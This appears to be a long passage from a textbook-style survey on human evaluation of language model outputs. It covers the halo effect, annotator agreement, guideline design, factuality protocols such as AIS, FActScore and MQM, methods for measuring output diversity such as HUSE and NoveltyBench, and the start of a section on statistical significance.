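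The researchers then calculated how much each kind of error lowered the overall rating. Refusals lowered it most. Factual errors, and misstatements of information in the request, had much less effect. The people giving overall ratings may not have minded these errors, or they may not have noticed them. Unlike the people looking for errors, they were not told to check facts on Google or Wikipedia. The calculation may also understate the effect of factual errors, because annotators agreed less about them than about refusals (0.64 against 0.94 on Gwet's AC1), and noisy labels weaken any measured relationship.

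Carelessness doesn't explain the result. As a check, the researchers sometimes paired an output with one that the same model had written for a different request, and annotators rated the misplaced output lower more than 97% of the time. But they also reported more factual errors in the misplaced outputs, even though answering the wrong question doesn't make a sentence false. Annotators seem to have formed a poor opinion of the whole text and then found fault with its parts, which psychologists call the halo effect. Elangovan and colleagues warn that the effect also works the other way, so that people take fluent, easy-to-read text to be true.

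In the second experiment, Hosking and colleagues varied the tone by instructing the models to sound authoritative or cautious. Annotators couldn't see these instructions. When Cohere's model Command was told to be cautious, it answered a question about sloe gin with "I don't know much about making sloe gin" and explained ordinary gin instead. When told to be assertive, it began with "Sure!" and gave a recipe. The researchers carefully checked a sample of outputs themselves to estimate the true error rates. The figures below leave out refusals.

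| Instruction to the model | Factual error rate, crowd workers | Factual error rate, researchers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction on tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowd workers' ranking is the exact reverse of the researchers'. The crowd workers found errors least often in the assertive outputs, but the researchers found errors in about a quarter of them.

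The researchers checked 300 outputs across five kinds of instruction, roughly 60 for each, so their own ranking could partly be luck. They also knew what they were testing. But the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is too large to be sampling error. Some errors are easy to miss. Command's ordinary recipe described sloes as "prune plums", but they are the fruit of the blackthorn, and an annotator who didn't know this would have had to look it up.

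Majority voting probably made the problem worse. Hosking and colleagues used the most common answer for each output, so one person who looked up a fact could be outvoted by others who hadn't. Adding annotators improved the panel in the example of 101 mediocre annotators, but it makes a panel worse when most people miss the error. If each annotator has a 30% chance of finding an error, the majority in a panel of three will find it 22% of the time, in a panel of five 16%, and in a panel of 25 only about 2%.

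Assertiveness also correlated with overall ratings (0.68), though this may be because better answers sound more assertive. Either way, the ratings are a poor guide to which model is more accurate.

### Telling people from machines

An earlier experiment also found that people judged texts by their surface. Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, asked 780 crowd workers whether a person or a machine had written short stories, news articles and recipes. Each worker judged five texts. Those who saw texts by people and by GPT-2 were right 57.9% of the time. Those who saw texts by people and by GPT-3, a much larger model from 2020, were right 49.9% of the time, no better than chance.

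Agreement was close to zero, but the workers shared a bias toward guessing "human". They made that guess about two thirds of the time in the GPT-3 groups, although people had written only half the texts. Many workers underestimated what a machine could write. One thought a machine wouldn't understand a pirate wanting to be at home with his wife and son, but GPT-3 had written the story. When workers explained their choices, they mentioned form, such as grammar and style, nearly twice as often as content.

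Clark and colleagues tried three kinds of brief training with 1,170 other workers. The best, in which workers practised on three examples and then saw the answers, raised accuracy to 55%. It also doubled the share of comments about content, so workers were reading differently, though they were right only slightly more often. Groups whose members agreed more were not more accurate.

People with relevant skills did better than crowd workers at the time. *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation* (Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer, 2021) used both English teachers and crowd workers. Gehrmann and colleagues cite it as evidence that telling human writing from that of the newest models required such experts or evaluators trained in person. The paper also surveyed 45 papers on generating stories, poems and other open-ended text, and found that the vast majority left out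 crucial details of how they had used crowd workers. Models have improved enormously since then, so these results are weak evidence of whether teachers could still tell the difference. They suggest that for some criteria a few skilled annotators are more useful than a large crowd, though each costs more.

### Annotators who use language models

A more recent source of shared error is that annotators may ask a language model for the answer. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers about collecting written answers from crowd workers. Of these, 44% said they had observed LLM use in their data. Of that group, 93.2% had expected it, but half were unsure what precautions to take. The most common ways to detect it were looking for a telltale writing style and suspiciously fast work.

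The survey was about written answers, and people may use a model to choose ratings at a quite different rate. That use would be harder to detect, because a click has no writing style. Nakamura and colleagues disabled copying and pasting for their crowd workers and added checks for bots. These measures make cheating less convenient, but a determined worker can still photograph the screen.

If several annotators consult the same model, the study has fewer independent judgments than it seems to have. Suppose 30% of workers consult the model, and three workers judge each text. On about 22% of texts, at least two of the three will pass on the model's answer, so its answer will be the majority vote. These workers will also agree with one another unusually often, which will raise kappa and make the data look more reliable than they are. If researchers use these judgments to test an LLM judge, they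 will partly be comparing one language model with another.

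## What annotation guidelines fix, and how they work for factuality

When annotators disagree because the instructions are unclear, researchers can rewrite the instructions, but even a simple question can take more work to clarify than one might expect. Elangovan and colleagues cite an example from Pradhan and colleagues, "Is there a dog in this image?" An annotator might not know whether to count a toy dog, a wolf, or a dog that is half out of the picture. Pradhan and colleagues suggest that, before the main work begins, some workers look for ambiguous images and a few of these be added to the instructions with the right answers.

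Words for the quality of a text are vaguer than words for objects, such as "dog". In *Common Law Annotations*, Lee, DeLucia and colleagues (2023) had pairs of researchers score chatbot replies from 1 to 5 for "information content". Under one pair's guidelines, annotators ask how many different remarks the reply could follow. "How so?" could follow almost anything, so it gets a 1. "Yeah, I love that" gets a 3, because it responds to something but only vaguely. To get a 5, a reply has to discuss something from the conversation in a specific way. Annotators can choose the description that fits the reply without having to decide what information is.

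### One reading or many

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) calls guidelines of this kind prescriptive, meaning that annotators should all apply the same reading even if they would have chosen another. Descriptive guidelines instead invite annotators to give their own views.

To compare the two, the researchers split 60 people into three groups of 20 and gave each group different instructions. All of them labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not hateful.

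| Instructions | Average agreement | Kappa |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| A short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The detailed guidelines raised agreement greatly. How common each answer was doesn't explain the increase, since the figures imply chance agreement of 67% to 71% in all three groups. The short definition didn't raise agreement, and people who had it disagreed about much the same posts as people giving their own view, so they probably kept using their own idea of hate speech.

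Guidelines can raise agreement without measuring what researchers want to know. Suppose a newspaper tells its annotators to prefer the shorter of two accurate summaries. They will agree more often, but the newspaper will learn only which summaries are shorter, not which ones its readers like. For preference, where people's response defines the criterion, the instructions should be descriptive. Low agreement then doesn't mean the data are bad, because tastes differ, though carelessness may also contribute. Röttger and colleagues point out that a representative picture of people's views needs dozens or even hundreds of annotators per text. They cite a study that used 641 annotators but could cover only 15 texts.

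For factuality, the guidelines should usually be prescriptive, because researchers don't want each annotator's personal idea of what counts as an error. Any disagreement then means that someone misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines have a gap. It can be hard to tell which. According to *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024), annotators usually don't record which rule they applied to each text, and the paper proposes that they should.

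No guidelines cover every case. Röttger and colleagues mention Facebook's content rules for moderators, which ran to 300 pages when a whistleblower shared them in 2021. Longer guidelines cover more cases but are harder to remember, and Elangovan and colleagues warn that too much detail can make annotators slower and less consistent.

### When everyone follows the same arbitrary rule

Guidelines can raise agreement without making the scores a better measure of the criterion. For example, researchers could get perfect agreement on information content by telling annotators to count the words, but the scores would be useless because a chatbot could get a 5 by rambling.

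Lee and colleagues tested whether this happens. Six pairs of researchers, working separately, got the same one-line definitions of appropriateness, information content and humanlikeness. The two members of each pair scored 50 chatbot replies independently, then spent 30 minutes on a video call settling their disagreements. Lee and colleagues compare this process to common law, in which rules grow out of earlier cases and so differ between countries.

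Two of the pairs rescored the same 50 replies after each discussion until their average kappa passed 0.7, then did the same with another 50. The other four pairs got new replies each round, and none reached 0.7 within five rounds. Each pair then wrote down its rules for crowd workers.

The pairs agreed fairly well about appropriateness, because all of them asked whether the reply made sense in the conversation, but they had very different ideas about information content. The study's appendix gives average scores for nine chatbots and for the human-written replies under each pair's guidelines, which show how these differences affected the ranking of one chatbot, GPT-3.

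| Pair | What earned a high score for information content | GPT-3's rank out of ten for information content | GPT-3's rank out of ten for appropriateness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Being specific to the conversation | 9th | 1st |
| 2 | Length, coverage and valid information | 7th | 2nd |
| 3 | Several distinct pieces of information | Joint last | 1st |
| 4 | Making sense and adding something new | 1st | 1st |
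| 5 | Reasoning, without repetition or digression | 4th | 1st |
| 6 | Long replies with many specifics | 9th | 1st |

These ranks are rough, since some of the averages seem to come from very few replies. Still, none of the six readings is absurd, and a company that wanted the most informative chatbot would have picked GPT-3 under the fourth pair's guidelines and rejected it under the sixth pair's.

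Agreement would not have helped the company choose between them. Crowd workers agreed most about information content when they used the fourth pair's guidelines, with a kappa of 0.54, against 0.09 to 0.30 for the others. But under those guidelines, a reply that makes no sense can't get more than a 2 for information, however much it contains. As a result, the chatbots' average scores for information and appropriateness have a correlation of 0.97, compared with −0.18 under the sixth pair's guidelines. The workers using the fourth pair's guidelines may have agreed so well about information because they were actually judging appropriateness.

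The written guidelines also left out some of what the researchers had settled in their discussions. The first pair reached an average kappa above 0.7. The crowd workers who used their guidelines had a kappa of 0.09 for information content, even though Lee and colleagues had selected workers who matched the researchers well in a trial.

### Flaws in published guidelines

*Defining and Detecting Vulnerability in Human Evaluation Guidelines* (Ruan, Wang and Wan, 2024) examined 227 guidelines from conference papers published from 2020 to 2022. Trained students checked each guideline for seven kinds of flaw, with an eighth category for anything else, and found at least one flaw in 77% of them. The most common flaws were ambiguous definitions of the task and rating scales without clear criteria.

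To illustrate the flaws, the researchers wrote a bad set of guidelines for judging summaries of film reviews. Annotators see a summary by a person first and then three by computer systems, so they know which is which and may favour the human one. They must rank the four for relevance, consistency, fluency and coherence without being told what these words mean or how to handle ties. They must also score each sentence separately and add up the scores, which makes no sense for coherence, because coherence is about how the sentences fit together.

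In one of the real examples, crowd workers had to choose the better caption for an image. "Better" meant more descriptive "and/or" more figurative, but it was also left to the worker's "subjective judgement". In Röttger and colleagues' terms, these instructions are partly prescriptive and partly descriptive. If two workers disagree, the researchers can't tell whether the workers have different tastes or one of them misunderstood the rule.

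The flaws on this list did not necessarily change any paper's result. The most serious are those that can favour one side of a comparison, such as letting annotators know which summary a person wrote.

### What factuality guidelines have to settle

Suppose a model writes: "Marie Curie, born in Warsaw in 1867, won two Nobel Prizes in physics." Curie won the physics prize in 1903 and the chemistry prize in 1911. An annotator who has to mark whole sentences as true or false must mark this one false. Someone who splits it into separate claims gets a different picture:

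- Curie was born in Warsaw: true.
- Curie was born in 1867: true.
- Curie won two Nobel Prizes: true.
- Both prizes were in physics: false.

Three of the four claims are true, so the sentence scores 75%. If the annotator had kept "won two Nobel Prizes in physics" as a single claim, the score would be two out of three, or 67%. The same sentence can therefore get 0%, 67% or 75% from three annotators who know the same facts about Curie.

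The unit is only one of the things that the guidelines have to settle.

| Decision | A case that forces it |
| --- | --- |
| Truth in the world, or support by a source? | The birth year is right, but the source doesn't mention it |
| What to do with claims nobody can check | "Curie often hummed while she worked" |
| Whether opinions count | "Curie was the greatest physicist of her time" |
| Whether omissions count | A biography leaves out the chemistry prize |
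| How long to search | Ten minutes of searching turn up nothing either way |

Support is easier to judge than truth, because the annotator only has to read the source. It is also the natural choice for a summary, which should reflect its article. But if the article is wrong, a faithful summary will be wrong too. An answer to a general question may come without a source, so the annotator has to find one.

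Guidelines need a rule for claims that nobody can check, because annotators can't tell whether they are true or false. Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues gave these claims their own category, "not checkable", in *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), where people marked errors in short texts, such as weather forecasts, that models had written from data. The limit on search time matters most for confident text, because hurried annotators miss many of its errors. If one study allows two minutes per claim and another allows twenty, their error rates aren't comparable.

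### Judging the whole text against a source

Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, avoid the question of truth altogether. Their protocol, Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS), tests whether a source supports everything in a text. The annotator works in two stages:

1. The annotator reads the text without the source and says whether all of it is understandable. If it isn't clear who "he" is, the text fails here.
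2. The annotator then sees the source and asks whether one could truthfully say "According to this source" followed by the text. The answer is yes only if the source supports every part.

For example, a user asks a chatbot how old George Harrison was when the album *Wonderwall Music* came out, and it replies "he was 25 years old". The annotator first works out that the reply means Harrison was 25 when the album came out. The source gives his birth date as 25 February 1943 and the album's release as November 1968. It never mentions the age of 25, but the dates imply it, so the reply passes.

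Hiding the source during the first stage makes annotators stricter about unclear text. Rashkin and colleagues found that annotators who could see the source tended to fill in what the text had left out.

The Curie sentence fails under this protocol because no accurate source would support all of it. The all-or-nothing rule is clear, but it penalizes long texts. Suppose a model gets 99% of its claims right and its errors are independent of each other. A text with one claim passes 99% of the time, but a text with 35 claims passes only about 70%.

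A text can also pass without being good, because the protocol doesn't penalise a summary for leaving out the main point. In the researchers' test on news summaries, a system that copied sentences from the article, which is a safe way to be faithful, passed 99.4% of the time. The reference summaries, which came from highlights that journalists wrote, passed only 54.1% of the time.

Nine full-time annotators were trained on the tasks, and five of them judged each text. They agreed well on whether the source supported a text, with an alpha of 0.69 to 0.79 depending on the dataset. Two of the researchers also judged a sample of texts from two of the datasets, discussing them until they reached a consensus. The annotators' agreement with that consensus was lower, at 0.54 and 0.61. The annotators applied the guidelines consistently, but more leniently than the researchers who wrote them. For example,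 one answer said that John Mayer had created a charity, while the source passage called the founder only "mayer", though the full name came up later. The annotators accepted the answer, but the researchers did not, probably because the surname alone left some doubt about who the founder was.

### Allowing partial support

One way to soften the all-or-nothing rule is to add a middle category. The organisers of the TREC 2024 RAG Track, part of a yearly evaluation campaign for search systems, did this when they evaluated 45 systems that search a collection of web pages and write an answer with citations. *Assessing Support for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) describes how people compared each sentence with a passage that it cited. They chose "full support" if the passage backed up everything in the sentence, "partial support" if it backed up some of it, and "no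 support" if it backed up none.

The researchers gave the same task to GPT-4o, a model from 2024. On 6,742 sentence-passage pairs, it chose the same label as the human judge 56% of the time, which gives a kappa of about 0.33 after correcting for chance. Much of the disagreement came from the middle category, "partial support". When the human judge chose that label, the model agreed only about half the time.

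A passage that contains everything in the Curie sentence except the subject of the second prize is labeled "partial support", and so is one that contains only the fact that Curie was born in Warsaw. An annotator may reasonably feel that the second passage is nearly useless and choose "no support", although this goes against the wording of the guidelines.

For another 4,165 pairs, the judges saw GPT-4o's label before choosing their own. Agreement rose to 72%, with a kappa of about 0.57. Seeing the label may have helped the judges notice something they would have missed, or they may have just gone along with it. The two sets covered different questions, which could also explain some of the difference.

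An independent judge then rechecked 537 cases in which the human judge and GPT-4o disagreed. Where the original judge hadn't seen the model's label, the independent judge sided with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the original judge 31% of the time. This shows that the human labels contained many mistakes, but not that the model was better overall, because the sample contained only disagreements and a single person rechecked them. Some judges overlooked support in the middle or at the end of a passage. Others seem to have accepted a sentence because they knew it was true, although under the guidelines only the passage counted.

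### Counting claims one by one

In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) removed the middle category by using a smaller unit than the sentence. They found that 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information, and argued that "partial support" is too subjective a label for these. They used atomic facts instead, which are short statements that each contain one piece of information. That information is either in the source or not, at least in principle.

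They tested the method on biographies of 183 people:

1. The researchers asked a model for a biography of each person and set aside any refusals.
2. Annotators split each biography into atomic facts, starting from a draft that another model had made.
3. Other annotators looked up each fact in the English Wikipedia and marked it as supported, not supported or irrelevant.
4. The researchers calculated the share of supported facts in each biography and averaged these shares.

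In symbols, if a biography *y* contains *n* facts, of which Wikipedia supports *s*, then:

f(*y*) = *s* / *n*

The model's FActScore is the average of f(*y*) over all the requests it answered. The Curie sentence would score 3/4. Two annotators checked a tenth of the data and gave the same label 88% to 96% of the time, depending on the model.

The method assumes that there is no debate about whether the source supports a fact, that every fact matters equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, makes the same assumptions. The researchers chose biographies and Wikipedia because these assumptions are reasonable there. They are less reasonable elsewhere. In medical advice, a wrong dose matters far more than a wrong approval date for the drug, but each would count as one error.

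The score also doesn't account for omissions. A model that only ever wrote "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw" would get 100%. A fact labeled "not supported" also isn't necessarily false. Min and colleagues examined 30 such facts from a system with a search engine. Wikipedia directly contradicted 13 of them. Seven others, such as a claim that an actor had given money to charity, were missing from pages where one would expect to find them. Five were opinions, three were annotator mistakes, and the last two had other causes. The score is therefore best read as the share of facts that a reader could confirm on Wikipedia.

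Splitting a text into facts also makes annotators less likely to be swayed by how well the whole text reads, because they look at one bare fact at a time. Elangovan and colleagues recommend it for this reason.

### Marking errors in translations

In translation the source is always available, and researchers care about style as well as meaning. MQM, the protocol that uses a formula to turn marked errors into a score, therefore has categories for awkward phrasing and grammar as well as for mistranslation and omission. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) uses the weights from Markus Freitag and colleagues (2021): 5 points for a major error, 1 for a minor one, and 0.1 for punctuation.

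If a Polish text correctly says Curie won her prizes in physics and chemistry, but the translation says both were in physics, that is presumably one major mistranslation, worth 5 points. If the Polish text already contains the mistake, a translation that preserves it is accurate. Like AIS, the protocol measures faithfulness to the source, but in much more detail.

All this detail gives annotators more to disagree about. Almaghout and colleagues compared separate rounds of annotation of the same translations, most of them several paragraphs long. On English–German and Chinese–English texts, agreement on the final scores was well below an alpha of 0.667, which many researchers treat as the minimum for even tentative conclusions. Almaghout's team doubts this threshold is realistic for such a difficult task. They also compared the highlighted errors using F1, a measure of overlap that runs from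 0 to 1.

| What two annotators had to agree on | F1 |
| --- | --- |
| That there is an error at a given place | 0.51 |
| That there is a major error there | 0.45 |
| That there is a minor error there | 0.33 |
| That the whole passage has no errors | 0.10 |

Minor errors are to some extent a matter of taste, and annotators have many chances to find one in a long text. The formula can also magnify small disagreements. If two annotators highlight the same word, but one calls it a minor error and the other a major one, their scores differ by 4 points. As translations improve, which system wins increasingly depends on minor errors, the ones annotators mark least consistently.

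Agreement was very high for translations from English into Egyptian Arabic, with alpha above 0.90. Annotators used the simpler protocol, Error Span Annotation, in which they choose the score themselves. Its guidelines tell them to give zero to any translation in the wrong language or variety, and they agreed because about 60% of the translations were in Modern Standard Arabic and received zero. The four language models in the study had the same instruction but gave these translations high scores because they were accurate.

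Unlike the models, the people followed a clear rule. But the agreement is weak evidence of how well people judge Arabic translations in general, since most of these decisions only required them to recognise the variety. The rule is sensible for a company that has promised its customers Egyptian Arabic, but a reader comfortable with Modern Standard Arabic might have found many of the translations useful.

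### Minutes per item and a new guideline for each task

Careful factuality judgments take a long time. Rashkin and colleagues timed their annotators once they were experienced, and Min and colleagues reported what they paid theirs. The total time for FActScore assumes that the whole $4 per biography went to wages of $15 to $25 an hour.

| Protocol | Item | Time per judgment | Total per item |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
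| AIS | Reply in a conversation | 73 seconds | 6 minutes for five annotators |
| AIS | Description of a table | 194 seconds | 16 minutes for five annotators |
| AIS | News summary | 264 seconds | 22 minutes for five annotators |
| FActScore | Biography with 26 to 41 facts | Not reported | 10 to 16 minutes |

Checking 170 summaries from a single system at 22 minutes each would take about 62 hours. Steps that make the judgments more reliable add to this time. Rashkin and colleagues' annotators took over 11 minutes to judge a summary during training, when they had to write down their reasons. They took about five minutes once they no longer had to, although practice probably explains some of the drop.

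The TREC organisers ran into the same problem. Systems could cite up to 20 passages for each sentence, and checking all of them would have cost too much, so the judges checked only the first passage cited. This let them cover more questions, but they could label a sentence "no support" even when its second citation supported it.

Writing the guidelines also takes work, and most of it doesn't carry over to other tasks. AIS is meant to be a general framework, but Rashkin and colleagues still needed separate instructions and interfaces for conversations, summaries and tables. For each, they ran a pilot of 50 to 100 items, studied the mistakes, and expanded the instructions as annotators reported difficult cases. FActScore's rules work for biographies because Wikipedia covers their subjects, but they would be little help with a cover letter or a plan for a birthday party. MQM has categories for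 currency formats and untranslated words, which are no use for judging a short story.

If a developer tried to save this effort by using one short instruction for every task, such as "mark any claim that is not factual", annotators would have to decide for themselves how to treat opinions, omissions and claims they can't check. Similarly, the annotators in Röttger and colleagues' experiment who got only a short definition of hate speech agreed no better than those who were simply giving their own opinion.

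## Why diversity cannot be judged one output at a time

Diversity is how much a model's outputs for the same request differ from one another, so annotators can't judge it from a single output. Suppose a model answers every request for a poem with the same excellent poem. Annotators who read one output at a time will correctly give it top marks every time, however careful their guidelines are. They can notice the repetition only if they see several outputs together.

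In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o for the best car to get in 2023. All five of the answers they print recommend the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid, while eight people who answered the same question named eight different cars. The RAV4 is a reasonable answer, so an annotator who saw it once would have no reason to object.

### Adding the model's own probabilities

Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang (2019), in *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation*, found a way to detect missing variety without showing anyone a set. Their method, HUSE, uses the fact that a language model assigns a probability to every possible text. The model in the example assigns nearly all its probability to its one poem and almost none to the poems that people write. HUSE works as follows:

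1. The researchers take 100 requests, each with an answer written by a person, and have the model answer each one once.
2. Twenty crowd workers rate each of the 200 texts from 1 to 5 for how typical it is, and the researchers average their ratings.
3. A program calculates how probable each text is under the model, adjusted for length.
4. The researchers treat each text as a point on a graph, with the average rating on one axis and the adjusted probability on the other.
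5. A program guesses whether each text came from a person or the model by looking at the 16 nearest points.
6. HUSE is twice the share of wrong guesses. It is 1 if the guesses are no better than coin tosses and 0 if they are all right.

The repetitive poet would score about 0. Its poem and the human poems all get high ratings, but its poem is far more probable than the others, so the program can easily tell them apart.

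Ratings and probabilities are enough because the best possible guess depends on only two quantities. If *p* is the probability that a person would write a text and *q* is the probability that the model would, then:

P(a person wrote it) = *p* / (*p* + *q*)

Nobody can calculate *p*, so HUSE uses typicality ratings instead. In a test on short Reddit comments, these ratings correlated at 0.92 with the logarithm of each comment's frequency. But annotators can't supply *q*, because they can see that a text is good but not how often the model would produce it, or which good texts it would almost never produce. HUSE therefore needs access to the model's probabilities.

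Repeating the procedure with the ratings alone gives a quality score, and the diversity score is 1 + HUSE − quality. Hashimoto and colleagues used these scores to study temperature, a setting that controls how strongly a model favors its most probable words.

| Task | Temperature | Quality | Diversity | HUSE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| News headlines | 1.0 | 0.58 | 0.95 | 0.53 |
| News headlines | 0.7 | 0.92 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
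| Chat replies | 1.0 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| Chat replies | 0.7 | 0.92 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

Someone using only the ratings would have chosen the lower temperature for both tasks. The higher temperature scores better on HUSE, because lowering the temperature reduced diversity more than it improved quality.

HUSE is hard to apply to today's general-purpose models. It uses the probability a model assigns to each output, which companies often don't give outsiders. If a model reasons before it answers, many chains of reasoning can lead to the same answer, and an exact probability would have to include all of them. The HUSE experiments also used single sentences, and it is unclear how a crowd worker would rate the typicality of a whole story. Even for sentences, each model at each setting needed 4,000 ratings.

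### Showing people the whole set

The more direct method is to show people several outputs and ask how diverse they are. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (Tevet and Berant, 2020) tested whether people can do this reliably. Crowd workers wrote five replies to the same text, as different in content as possible, then chose one of their replies and reworded it five times. For the question "So what did I miss in the first 20 minutes?", one varied set included "Pretty much everything" and "Why do you even care?", while a reworded set included "Not much" and "It was pretty dull".

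Ten other workers rated the diversity of each set from 1 to 5. The researchers then checked how often a cutoff on a set's average rating would correctly identify which kind of set it was. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Method | Story endings | Chat replies | Sentence completions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 95% | 81% | 89% |
| Best automatic metric for the task | 90% | 79% | 82% |
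| Share of distinct words and phrases | 77% | 67% | 68% |

People did best on all three tasks, though only slightly for chat replies, and newer metrics may have closed some of the gap.

People found it hard to separate diversity from other qualities. In a pilot, they gave low diversity ratings to sets that were varied but badly written. In the main study, workers therefore rated the quality of one reply first and were then told to ignore quality. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) suggests that the same bias may explain why one method did relatively worse on diversity with human judges than with an automatic score. When Tevet and Berant asked workers only about variety of wording, the workers still tended to give higher ratings to sets with varied content. This may be partly justified, since changing what a text says almost always means changing its words.

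The pilot also showed that people struggle with sets of more than ten outputs. Asking about two outputs at a time makes each question easier, but ten outputs make 45 pairs. Tevet and Berant cut the sets to five replies, or ten pairs, to make this affordable. Rating pairs still cost three times as much as rating whole sets, and the results correlated less strongly with the model's temperature (0.74 against 0.81).

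Rating whole sets takes less work, but people still have to read all the texts. In a study of 170 requests, three annotators comparing two models would read a total of 1,020 texts to judge quality from one output per request, and 10,200 to judge diversity from ten.

### What a diversity guideline has to settle

A guideline for diversity has to specify how researchers produce the set as well as how annotators judge it.

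| Decision | Why it matters |
| --- | --- |
| How many outputs | If a model compares time to a river in 80% of its metaphors, 36% of pairs will include another metaphor, but 89% of sets of ten will |
| Which settings | A higher temperature gives more variety, and often more mistakes |
| A new conversation each time, or one long one | A model that can see its earlier answers can avoid repeating them |
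| What counts as different | Two stories may have the same plot but different names |
| What counts as valid | Ten kinds of nonsense are very diverse |
| Whether variety is wanted | A question with one right answer should always get that answer |

Collecting a model's answers in one conversation instead of separate ones can change the conclusion about its diversity. When Zhang and colleagues started a new conversation for each answer, three leading models of the time gave less varied answers than eight people. When the researchers kept asking for a different answer in the same conversation, the models roughly matched the people.

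What counts as different depends on the task. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a separate definition for each of eight kinds of task. For a maths problem, a different method counts but a different answer doesn't. For a riddle, the creative elements should differ, and for advice, the viewpoint should.

To test these definitions, the researchers asked 22 people to label 105 pairs of answers as "same" or "different". Half saw the definition for the task, and the other half only had to judge whether a user would find the answers meaningfully different. The two groups' majority votes correlated at 0.90. Detailed instructions made much less difference here than in the hate speech experiment, probably because many of the pairs were easy. Annotators agreed 99% of the time on questions with one right answer but only 74% of the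 time on creative writing. The study left out maths problems because the annotators lacked the skills to judge them.

The validity check matters most at high temperatures. One of the story endings that Tevet and Berant generated at a temperature of 1.1 was "They co-worker matter how bad the fire was." It differs from the other endings, but it shouldn't count toward the model's diversity.

Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, build this check into their definition of diversity. They consider only valid answers and calculate:

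diversity = e^*H* / *N*

Here *N* is the number of possible valid answers, and *H* is the entropy of the model's valid answers, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over them. For example, a request to name a US state at random has 50 valid answers. A model that names each state equally often scores 1, while one that names only Texas and Ohio, equally often, scores 2/50, or 0.04.

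Nobody can list every valid story, so the researchers needed a rubric to judge validity for open-ended requests. Each output gets a score from 1 to 10 for grammar, for whether it makes sense and is relevant, and for overall quality. Three of the researchers scored 100 outputs this way and agreed fairly well on overall validity (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.759). An LLM judge then scored the rest, because one experiment had a million possible continuations (100 choices at each of three steps). An output counted as valid only if it scored at least 9 on all three measures, and by this rule the judge matched human labels 80.9% of the time.

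The alpha of 0.759 is therefore evidence that people can agree on whether a single text is valid, but not that they agree about diversity, which the researchers calculated automatically. In *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), four experts judged both quality and diversity. The reliability of their quality ratings was 0.907, but their kappa for diversity was only 0.268. These figures aren't directly comparable, since the first describes the average of all four experts' ratings, but a kappa of 0.268 is low.

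### Leaving the comparison to a program

Because reading whole sets takes so much work, researchers often have people judge a small sample and leave the rest to a program. For NoveltyBench, the researchers labelled 1,100 pairs of outputs according to whether a user who had seen one would benefit from seeing the other. They trained a classifier on 1,000 pairs and tested it on the other 100, where it matched the human labels 79% of the time (an appendix says 71%). The classifier then sorted ten outputs per request into groups of equivalent answers. GPT-4o averaged 2.9 groups per request and Claude 3 Opus averaged 2.0.

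Small errors in judging pairs can distort these counts. Suppose the classifier misjudges a fifth of pairs, with independent errors that are equally likely whether the two answers match or differ. On average, it would sort ten versions of one answer into about two groups, and ten different answers into five or six. The distortion is probably smaller in practice for near-identical answers, which are easy to recognise, but a score of 2.0 may still mean that the model gave only one distinct answer.

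In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 31,250 human judgments, with 25 people judging each item. These people rated the quality of single answers or chose the better of two, but nobody rated the diversity of a set of answers. The study's main finding, that models repeat themselves and one another, comes from a program that scores how similar two texts are in meaning. When a model answered the same request 50 times, the average similarity between its answers was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

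Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) that any two answers to the same request will look similar on this scale. They used Jiang and colleagues' data to compare answers that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of the pairs were above 0.8. That share is well below the 61% that Jiang and colleagues reported for all same-request pairs at one setting, so the models seem to repeat ideas, though less than the raw scores suggest. Schaeffer and colleagues used programs to decide which ideas were different, so their figures also lack a human check.

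Recent studies that asked people about diversity were small. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025) calls human evaluation the most reliable method but used it on only 18 requests. In *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026), people compared sets of outputs from two methods for 40 requests, and an automatic diversity score matched their choice in 88% of cases. But people chose the same method for 35 of the 40 requests, so a program that always picked that method would have matched their choice just as often.

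Researchers also need human answers to the same requests to judge whether a model is repetitive. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 80.5% of the metaphors for time from 15 recent models involved a river, but people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and nobody has measured how often they would do so today. The researchers asked crowd workers to answer three of the requests, but discarded the results because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

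## How many judgments one comparison needs

The company that tested two versions of its summarisation program on 170 articles got a result of 95 to 75, which could easily have been luck. The number of judgments it needs depends mostly on the size of the true difference between the versions. A few dozen are enough to detect a large difference, but a small one can take thousands.

### Significance, power and the smallest detectable difference

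A significance test assumes that the two versions are equally good. The p-value is the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one if that assumption is true. By convention, researchers call a result significant if the p-value is below 5%. With 170 articles, one version has to win at least 99 for the result to be significant.

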